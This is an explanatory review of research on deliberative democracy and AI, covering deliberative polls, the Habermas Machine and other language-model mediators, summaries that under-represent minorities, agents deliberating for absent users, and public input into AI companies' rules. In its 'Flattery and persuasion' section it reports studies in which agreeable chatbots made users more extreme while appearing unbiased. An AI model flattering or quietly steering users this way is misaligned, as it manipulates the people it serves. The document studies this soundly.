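*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) covers all 22 events in which researchers had measured the index, with 427 participants in total. The index rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. The change was a statistically significant rise in 14 events and a significant fall in one. In the other seven, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The study compares scores before and after each event, so it can't rule out that people become more consistent simply by answering the questions twice.

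Long events for ordinary citizens reliably went with large gains when they included early activities to build trust, had no vote at the end and had little direct influence on a decision. Gains were small or absent when interest groups deliberated about a decision that affected them, and in short events that ended in a vote without trust-building. Veri and Niemeyer suggest that an approaching vote encourages people to defend a side. There were only 22 events, so some of these patterns depend on one or two cases, and no event combined trust-building with a vote. If the patterns are right, they are a mixed result for Stanford's platform. Its groups don't vote on policy, but many meet for only an hour or two after a brief introduction.

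The index also can't detect shared mistakes. A group whose members all wrongly believed a bridge was about to collapse, and all voted to close it, would be perfectly consistent.

### Do the changes last?

Ten months after the 2019 weekend in Dallas, most of the shift in participants' opinions had reversed, and they no longer differed clearly from the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this matters little for a public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, and people naturally forget the arguments once they return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a fair defence if officials want advice on a decision they are about to make. But a government that follows such advice can't assume that the public, or even the participants, will still support the decision a year later.

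The organisers found a more surprising difference in voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The organisers attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing. An effect of that size from one weekend a year earlier would be extraordinary, and it would be easier to believe if a similar event had also produced it.

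In October 2022, having taken part in the online climate poll had no strong overall effect on which party people wanted to control Congress. The effect varied with how important people considered climate. Among those who called it the most important issue, participants were about 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who called it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want one. The same comparison for crime, which the groups hadn't discussed, showed no such difference.

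The organisers conclude that deliberation led people to vote on the issue they had considered. But people rated the importance of climate and gave their party preference in the same survey, a year after the event. Some may have chosen a party first and then adopted its priorities.

### Who takes part, and who measures the results

Even when organisers invite people at random, those who accept may be unusually open to changing their minds. In the Dallas poll, participants gave up a long weekend, while the control group only answered questionnaires. Fishkin and colleagues respond that the two groups were similar in demographics, party allegiance and opinions of people they disagreed with, and differed on only two of seven questions about general political knowledge. These similarities make the comparison more credible, but they don't show whether the groups were equally willing to reconsider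 their views.

A Norwegian study had two groups deliberate about different topics, with each group serving as the control for the other. Everyone in both groups had agreed to take part, so a difference between them is hard to attribute to the kind of people who volunteer.

Online events also make it easy to leave. In the 32-country poll, the organisers assigned 7,863 people to at least one group, but the analysis covers only the 6,342 (about 81%) who completed both surveys. The sessions totalled five hours, and participants attended for 2.4 hours on average. In the senators' experiment, 32 people joined a discussion but never completed the final survey. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted their data so that the three conditions matched on characteristics such as age, party and education, but reweighting cannot recover the opinions of people who left because they found the discussion pointless.

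Most of the evidence about Stanford's platform comes from people who built it or run events on it. Fishkin and Gelauff also co-wrote the paper on the Finnish trial. An outside research institute, NORC at the University of Chicago, recruited the samples for both America in One Room polls, and the organisers have published the data from the climate poll for others to check. But the organisers still choose the topics, write or commission the briefings, and decide which outcomes to report. An independent team could remove much of the doubt by choosing the outcomes before an event and following up everyone the organisers invited, including those who declined or left early.

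## Language models as mediators and summarisers

Language models can draft a new text that most members of a group could sign. A deliberative poll instead produces survey percentages, and Polis produces a ranked list of statements that individual people wrote. Researchers have also used language models to suggest politer wording in arguments, summarise thousands of comments, and speak for absent people.

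The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher of public debate. It mediates between participants, who write to the program rather than to each other.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had groups of about five people work through one question in roughly 15 minutes:

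1. Each person privately writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to decide which drafts the group sees.
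5. The participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The program uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The way the program combines rankings favours compromises. Suppose five people rank three drafts about the voting age:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
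|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower it now | Try local elections first | Keep it at 18 |
| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try local elections first | Lower it now |
| One person | Try local elections first | Lower it now | Keep it at 18 |

The draft that proposes trying local elections first wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, even though it is only one person's favourite. When no draft beats all the others, the program uses the Schulze method, which compares chains of head-to-head victories. Adding near-copies of a draft doesn't split its vote.

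*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of collecting them directly. A wrong prediction can keep a good draft from reaching the group, but it can't make the group accept a poor one, because the group holds a real vote in step 5.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

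This is a modest lead in satisfaction, and the human mediators were trained amateurs rather than professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

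About two-thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might like a revision only because they worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but the program wrote some of the revisions without using those criticisms. Participants ranked the revisions that used them higher.

The researchers also measured how far people's own opinions converged. Their index is the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

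Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge. A mediator's statement therefore seems to help groups converge, but an AI may not have to write it. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they had preferred the human mediator's statement.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

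Finally, the researchers tried the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Agreement within groups rose as before. The researchers also found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which most citizens' assemblies treat as essential.

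### What its designers think it can do

Several of the designers were later more cautious in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They think a program like theirs could let far more people take part, but note that they tested groups of no more than five. A statement that a thousand people endorse could be short and bland. It would also be hard to check, because nobody can easily read a thousand opinions to see whether the program invented some of the views it attributes to them.

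The designers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the program would draft a statement for each table. It would then merge those statements in groups of ten, and merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the text at every stage and see where a point disappeared. The designers present this as a proposal that still needs testing.

Two other problems could arise in groups of any size. The model that predicts rankings may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, which would give them less influence without their knowing it. The system also relies on people being honest. Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie, because no government was going to act on their statements. For the same reason, the experiments provide no evidence about whether governments would act on such statements.

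The designers also acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. They intend the statements to give people something to criticise, amend or reject, not to be binding.

### Helping people who talk to each other

Other researchers let participants talk and give the model a smaller role. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that suggests new wording for messages in online political arguments, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. In a randomised trial, giving one person the assistant led their partner to rate the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, so the trial shows that the assistant increased satisfaction and tolerance, but not that it improved judgment.

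Accuracy is easier to test with a "hidden profile", a task in which each member of a group has different clues and only the combined clues reveal the right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to discuss three job candidates by text chat and choose the best. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model that did not know the right answer could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early favourite.

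All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a model and 32.6% of those without. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

This is an impressive gain, but the measure counts a group as correct only if it is unanimous. The model also made groups much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Part of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two people already had the right answer and the third joined them. That would help a hiring committee that needs everyone's consent, but not one that decides by majority.

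An earlier and larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A model facilitator led people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decision. The later experiment used a newer model, GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, which may explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in task, group size and what the facilitator did.

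Participants' ratings may not show whether a facilitator is useful. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups dividing money between charities gave the same average satisfaction rating, 4.5, with no facilitator and with each of two kinds of AI facilitation. They also felt about equally heard. Such ratings also leave out people who decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would run it.

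### Do summaries leave out minority views?

Summarising is probably the most widely useful of these jobs, because large consultations such as Bowling Green's produce more comments than officials can read.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise batches of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for policymaking. The researchers used these ratings to train a scoring program, which they applied to summaries from 18 models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and the order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result.

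The ratings measure satisfaction with the summary, and the comparison of all 18 models relies on the scoring program. The program's scores matched human ratings better than those of general-purpose language models, but the correlation was still only about 0.48. Its ranking of five models on how well they represented people had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily happen by chance with so few models. The finding is a good reason to check summaries for missing minority views, but not to trust one model over another.

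A summary can leave out a minority's view even if it has no political bias. If 15 of 300 people hold a view, a ten-sentence summary that divides space in proportion to support would give that view half a sentence. The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight, but a minority there was typically one or two people in a group of five, and they had a second chance to object. People whose comments go into a city's summary usually don't get that second chance.

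One alternative is to produce several statements instead of one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes a method for doing this. To produce five statements for 100 people, a model first writes one that some group of 20 strongly supports. It then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone is covered. Like the proportional lists that researchers have proposed for Polis, this gives a minority its share of the statements. The result reads less like a consensus, but an official can see from it that people disagreed.

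### Flattery and persuasion

A mediator could also change people's minds in ways they don't notice. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review experiments in which chatbots that agreed with their users made them more extreme and more certain. Users thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones biased, although the researchers had made both equally biased in opposite directions. A questionnaire asking participants whether the mediator was fair could therefore miss flattery. Other studies in their review found that AI-written messages shift opinions on policy as effectively as human-written ones.

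Tests so far have found little sign that mediators push opinion in a consistent direction. In the virtual citizens' assembly, the Habermas Machine's statements sometimes favoured one side of a group's opinions, but this did not significantly predict which way the group moved. The analysis measured only which side a statement favoured, so it could have missed persuasive wording or examples.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on their opinions with an AI before a group discussion. Their overall change of opinion was no different from that in two comparison conditions, though more of it happened before the discussion. The researchers conclude that the AI did not systematically steer people. Flattery could still have pushed people in opposite directions without affecting the average, by making each side surer of what it already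 believed, but this is less likely because opinions within the groups that had used the AI ended up closer together.

When people see the AI's text also matters. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing people a finished consensus statement may amount to "leading the witness". The Habermas Machine asks for everyone's opinion first, which at least leaves a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's text.

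### Accepting a decision you voted against

When a group has to decide without reaching agreement, some members lose. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it by letting people hear from those on the other side.

In one study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals, one of which was a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants, arranged by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal, and could listen to recordings of those participants describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

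Seeing the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, among people who had not done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the people who did the interview felt more invested in the process and took losing harder. The interview did make people feel more heard. Seeing the chart did not noticeably change anyone's support for the policies.

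But there was no real decision. The researchers showed every participant a result in which they lost. The profiles on the chart were real, but the researchers chose which ones to include so that the crowd seemed to support that result. Participants who saw the chart reported a much better understanding of how the decision was reached. One had doubted the percentages until hearing their own recording, which convinced them that the profiles were real.

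The experiment measured people's satisfaction with the process, not the quality of the process. People could accept a rigged decision after seeing the same display, so outsiders need to scrutinise how a government chooses which voices to include.

### Sending an AI in your place

Some projects use AI to represent people who are absent from a discussion. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), a model played characters from groups missing from a student assembly. Students liked having their blind spots pointed out, but some worried that the characters could misrepresent real people or create a false sense of representation. The study again measured satisfaction, and the people whose views the model imitated had no part in it.

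Habermolt is a public website that gives each user an AI agent to deliberate for them (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without asking the user first. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents propose. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. It puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update them, so some of the rankings it combines include positions that no agent chose.

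The researchers had data from 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They looked mainly at process, and their findings are discouraging:

- **Agents sound alike.** Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more similar to each other (0.745 on a scale where 1 means identical) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them may differ from the rest.
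- **Users rarely check.** Of 91 users whose agents the site hosted, only 8 ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but they may also never have looked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and concluded that there is a trade-off. Statements that represent everyone tend to be vague, and specific ones lose support. But they had two language models do the scoring, and these disagreed:

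| | Represents the agents: GPT-5.4 mini | Represents the agents: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Specific enough to act on (1–5): GPT-5.4 mini | Specific enough to act on (1–5): Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The percentages show how often each statement beat a plain AI summary when the scoring model compared them using one agent's opinion and notes at a time. Being specific greatly reduced a statement's support when GPT did the scoring, but reduced it very little when Claude did. The scores did not come from the users themselves, so the size of the trade-off between specificity and support is unknown for real people.

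Deliberation is supposed to give people the chance to change their minds, and even an agent that represented its user's opinions perfectly would leave this out. The agent can update its notes when it reads a good argument against its user's opinion, but the user may never hear the argument.

### Is agreeing with a text deliberation?

Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI widely because in-person deliberation is too expensive to include more than a few hundred people. AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise what they write and moderate what they post, and each extra participant requires only a little more computing. It can also translate for people whom a discussion in one language would exclude. Enríquez and colleagues concede that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such systems work reliably elsewhere.

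Critics reply that these systems can produce agreement without deliberation. Zaghouani reviews several who say this about the Habermas Machine. One of them, Volpe, points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Others object that a system built to maximise endorsement can hide conflicts between values, and that participants can't see whose views shaped each phrase.

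The objection has force because the Habermas Machine's participants exchange very few reasons. Each person explains an opinion to a program, then reads a text containing the reasons the program selected. The people who read each other's opinions directly came closer to deliberating. Their views did not converge, but that is a failure only if the goal is agreement. People may also endorse a statement because it is well written, or vague enough to suit everyone.

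The advocates' own principles support part of this criticism. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that finds agreement in what people have written and AI that writes the consensus itself, which they say risks replacing human deliberation. By that standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine. Enríquez and colleagues also recommend offering several options instead of one, and requiring people to approve what an AI writes.

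The machine's designers reasonably answer that common ground can include a clear account of what people still disagree about. On this view, the statement works like a chairperson's draft, and the deliberation happens when people argue over it. That makes the tool useful to a committee that has to produce a document anyway. It also means a high endorsement rating isn't evidence that the public supports a policy.

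Some newer designs leave more of the reasoning to people. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses AI characters, based on real people's recorded views, to teach users how to find a consensus themselves. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) presents BCause, which turns a meeting transcript into an argument map that people can continue online. Zaghouani proposes checking AI-written statements by removing one person's contribution, generating the text again, and seeing which clauses change. Participants could then see whether their argument affected the statement, and challenge the wording if it didn't.

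## Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics or write erotica for an adult who asks. These rules affect people in almost every country, but the employees who write them aren't accountable to voters. Since 2023, several companies and a non-profit have asked samples of the public what the rules should be.

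For public input to reach a model, someone has to recruit people, collect their views, decide which views count, turn those into written rules or training data, train the model, and test whether it behaves differently. The public usually only gives its views, and researchers and company staff do the rest. A view can drop out or change meaning at any step.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a list of principles, the "constitution". A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and these choices become training data. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that tests ways for society to shape AI. They trained one model on Anthropic's list and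 another on a list from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that they believe the latter was the first language model trained on rules from a public process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample meant to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The company couldn't track race. The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilot studies without this filter attracted spam. The filter probably excluded much of the public, since far fewer people read about AI and discuss it than have heard of it. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

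The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes each.

The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, because there were 275 statements after moderation. But one of their main examples of how the models differ involves a principle in the public's constitution against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. Participants endorsed that principle, but it matches one of the organisers' seed statements almost word for word.

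Moderators kept about a quarter of the statements participants wrote. They removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some that couldn't be implemented by training a model on a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." In 2023 a chatbot had no way to contact the police, so the moderators treated this statement as irrelevant. A current model that can send emails could contact them, and whether it should is a difficult question of values.

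The researchers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies together the levels of agreement in the two opinion groups. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. This made the two models easier to compare, but it also meant that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much agreement a public principle needed. The effective cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.63 and be left out.

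Finally, three researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Nobody had asked participants which principles mattered most to them or what the model should do when two conflicted, so the constitution has no ranking of principles and no rule for resolving conflicts.

### What the public's constitution changed

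By the researchers' count, the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, being easy to understand and adapting to people with disabilities. It also had more principles about what the model should do than about what it should avoid.

The two models' training differed only in the constitution, and their abilities were nearly identical. The last two rows show Elo scores, a type of rating first used in chess, calculated here from people's choices between the models' answers.

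| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent on all of these measures, but the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly higher on harmlessness. The 22-point gap was barely statistically significant and means that raters would prefer that model's answers about 53% of the time. The gap may have more to do with wording than with the public's values, because Anthropic's text used the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had removed repetition from the public's version.

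The public's model scored as less biased than the other in all nine categories of a social bias test, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But a model can also score well by declining to guess, and this one seemed more likely than the other to decline questions about political opinions.

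Because of that caution, the model trained on the public's rules scored lower on another test, which compares a model's answers with American opinion polls. Its answers matched public opinion less well by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The lower scores aren't necessarily a failure, since someone can hold firm views on abortion and still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument.

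The public's model gave more information on questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues designed these prompts to bring out differences, so the results don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. They also didn't directly test whether either model followed its constitution, and they trained only one model on each, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

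The experiment had a small effect on Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. According to the model card, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The other public principles didn't replace Anthropic's list.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI also began with experiments. In a June 2023 pilot with CIP, members of the American public ranked the risks of AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking was meant to inform how developers test models and decide whether to release them.

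That May, OpenAI had offered ten grants of $100,000 for designing democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winning projects included video discussions, collections of example cases, and a method for producing several statements that together represent a population's views. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments were not intended to be binding. In January 2024 it reported that some teams had found that opinions changed from day to day, and that many had struggled to recruit people with limited digital access. It then set up a team to develop the ideas further.

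In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wrote that it wanted "much more broad public input" in future. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

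The 80% figure doesn't mean that people approve of 80% of the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and other prompts could have produced more disagreement or less. The ranking model was also trained on earlier data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because it could predict what they like, even where the Model Spec was vague.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the text and kept those that raised agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

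Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reproduces one they adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, candidate or party, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not carry out two popular requests. The company declined to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

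The adopted change clarified a rule, while the other two would have let the model do something new. Similarly, proposals in Spanish local governments were more likely to survive if they didn't challenge existing policy. OpenAI had also said that changes to its highest-level rules were the least likely to pass.

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political messages is still a good one. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no occasion to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. This is a reason not to make such a survey binding, but participants are still owed an explanation, which OpenAI gave.

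The participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of them, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. Many of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of the two above.

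To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched about 75% of the comparisons in the crowd's combined ranking. Chance would give 50% in both cases. The criteria therefore predicted the group's average preference fairly well, but individual preferences only weakly.

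### Meta's polls and the Global Dialogues

Meta commissioned deliberative polls from Stanford instead of asking people to vote alone. The 2023 poll on generative AI, which Goyal and colleagues later analysed, took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and could behave in human-like ways, provided users knew about it.

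These participants had deliberated first, so the results are better evidence of considered opinion than a quick vote would be. But broad support for a practice "as long as people are informed" leaves the difficult decisions to Meta, such as whether a line in its terms of service counts as informing people.

CIP's Global Dialogues cover more countries in less depth. Since 2024, CIP has regularly surveyed about 1,000 people at a time, in around 70 countries, on subjects such as trust in AI and emotional reliance on chatbots. Participants use Remesh to write answers and vote on each other's. Repeating the survey can show whether attitudes change as people use AI more. CIP works independently of any one company, so the results affect a model only if a developer decides to use them.

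### Who writes the rules in late 2026

Company staff still write the rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute some improvements in the September 2025 version to the 2025 survey, but their summaries of the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no public consultation.

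Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a long document that explains the company's reasoning instead of listing short principles. Anthropic staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Neither company's process gives the public a vote or a right to a reply. On Taiwan's petition platform and Barcelona's Decidim, officials must at least explain a refusal, whether by rule or by custom.

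| Project | Who took part | Who framed the questions | Discussion or voting? | Would another method give the same result? | Documented change to a deployed model or its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans already following AI | Anthropic and CIP, then participants | Voting | Untested, though the data are public | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
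| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Varied between ten teams | The teams | Both | The teams did different tasks, so can't be compared | None |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Ranking answers alone | Partly: two automated methods overlapped, but a researcher found more | Clearer wording in the Model Spec |
| Meta's AI poll, 2023 | 1,529 people in four countries | Meta and Stanford | Discussion, then a survey | Untested | None |
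| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people per round in around 70 countries | CIP | Voting on written answers | Untested | None |

Even a change in the written rules may not change the behaviour users see. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its Model Spec and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

The fifth column is the weakest part of the record. The result of Collective Constitutional AI depends on two opinion groups, and Gelauff found that the number of groups in Polis often changes when someone recalculates it from the final votes. Anyone could use the published data to see which principles would survive with three groups or a different cut-off. Hitzig and colleagues say that different prompts, participants or ways of combining answers would lead to different criteria.

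### Does evidence about facts carry over to values?

Much of the best evidence for collective judgment comes from tasks with a right answer, such as guessing a quantity or forecasting an election. No one can check the answer to a question like whether a chatbot should write erotica, although advocates of public input to AI often cite the wisdom of crowds.

One reply is that what people want is still a fact to discover. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, whose lead author works for Remesh, takes this approach furthest. It describes a hypothetical table with a row for every person and a column for every possible future, recording what each person would prefer after careful thought. Filling in that table would be a factual task. Larger samples would reduce random error, and researchers could predict missing entries and check the predictions, much as Hitzig and colleagues did with new answers.

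Others argue that some values are better founded than others. Most people now think slavery was wrong, even in places where a majority once accepted it. If values can be better or worse founded, a varied group might notice moral considerations that a few employees overlook, just as it can notice facts they miss. The disability principle in Claude 3 is a modest example, since the public suggested it and Anthropic's staff evidently thought it an improvement.

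The objection is that averaging people's answers helps with factual questions only because their errors can cancel out. When one person wants a chatbot to write political propaganda and another wants it to refuse, neither is necessarily mistaken, and a compromise may be no better than either position.

Nor does knowing what everyone wants always settle what the group wants. Suppose a user asks for a one-sided political essay, and the public divides into three equal groups:

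| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Write it | Add the other side | Refuse |
| Group 2 | Add the other side | Refuse | Write it |
| Group 3 | Refuse | Write it | Add the other side |

Two-thirds of people would rather the model wrote the essay than added the other side, two-thirds would rather it added the other side than refused, and two-thirds would rather it refused than wrote the essay. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one. If the company first asks people to choose between writing the essay and adding the other side, and then puts the winner against refusing, the model refuses. If it starts with adding the other side against refusing, the model writes the essay, even though nobody's opinion has changed. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* concedes that turning its table into a decision requires a rule for combining preferences,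 but takes no position on which rule is right.

Revel and Pénigaud think such results should guide decisions but not bind anyone. They also warn that an organisation could use the results to justify a decision it had already made.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evidence from factual tasks also applies to measuring what people think, and to the ways a procedure can distort it. A dominant speaker, a slanted seed statement or a block of fake accounts can move a group's answer whether or not a right answer exists. But evidence that a group's answer got better doesn't apply to questions of values. In Becker's networks, accuracy improved because people with worse guesses revised them more. On a question of values, a person who doesn't revise their answer may just be stubborn, and an organiser has no agreed way to tell whether they are.

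Many disputes about AI also contain a factual question that someone could test. Before asking the public whether chatbots should write tailored political messages, a company could run an experiment to measure how much such messages change people's votes, so that participants wouldn't have to guess at the risk.

### Manipulation

A recruited sample is harder to manipulate than an open website, because an attacker has to get fake participants into the survey company's panel. But a small number could be enough to change the result. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average statement received at most about 140 votes. Suppose 70 people in each of two opinion groups vote on a statement, and 61 in each group agree. The statement scores about 0.74 and enters the constitution. If five fake accounts join one group and vote against it, the score falls to 0.69 and the statement is left out, although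 87% of the real participants supported it.

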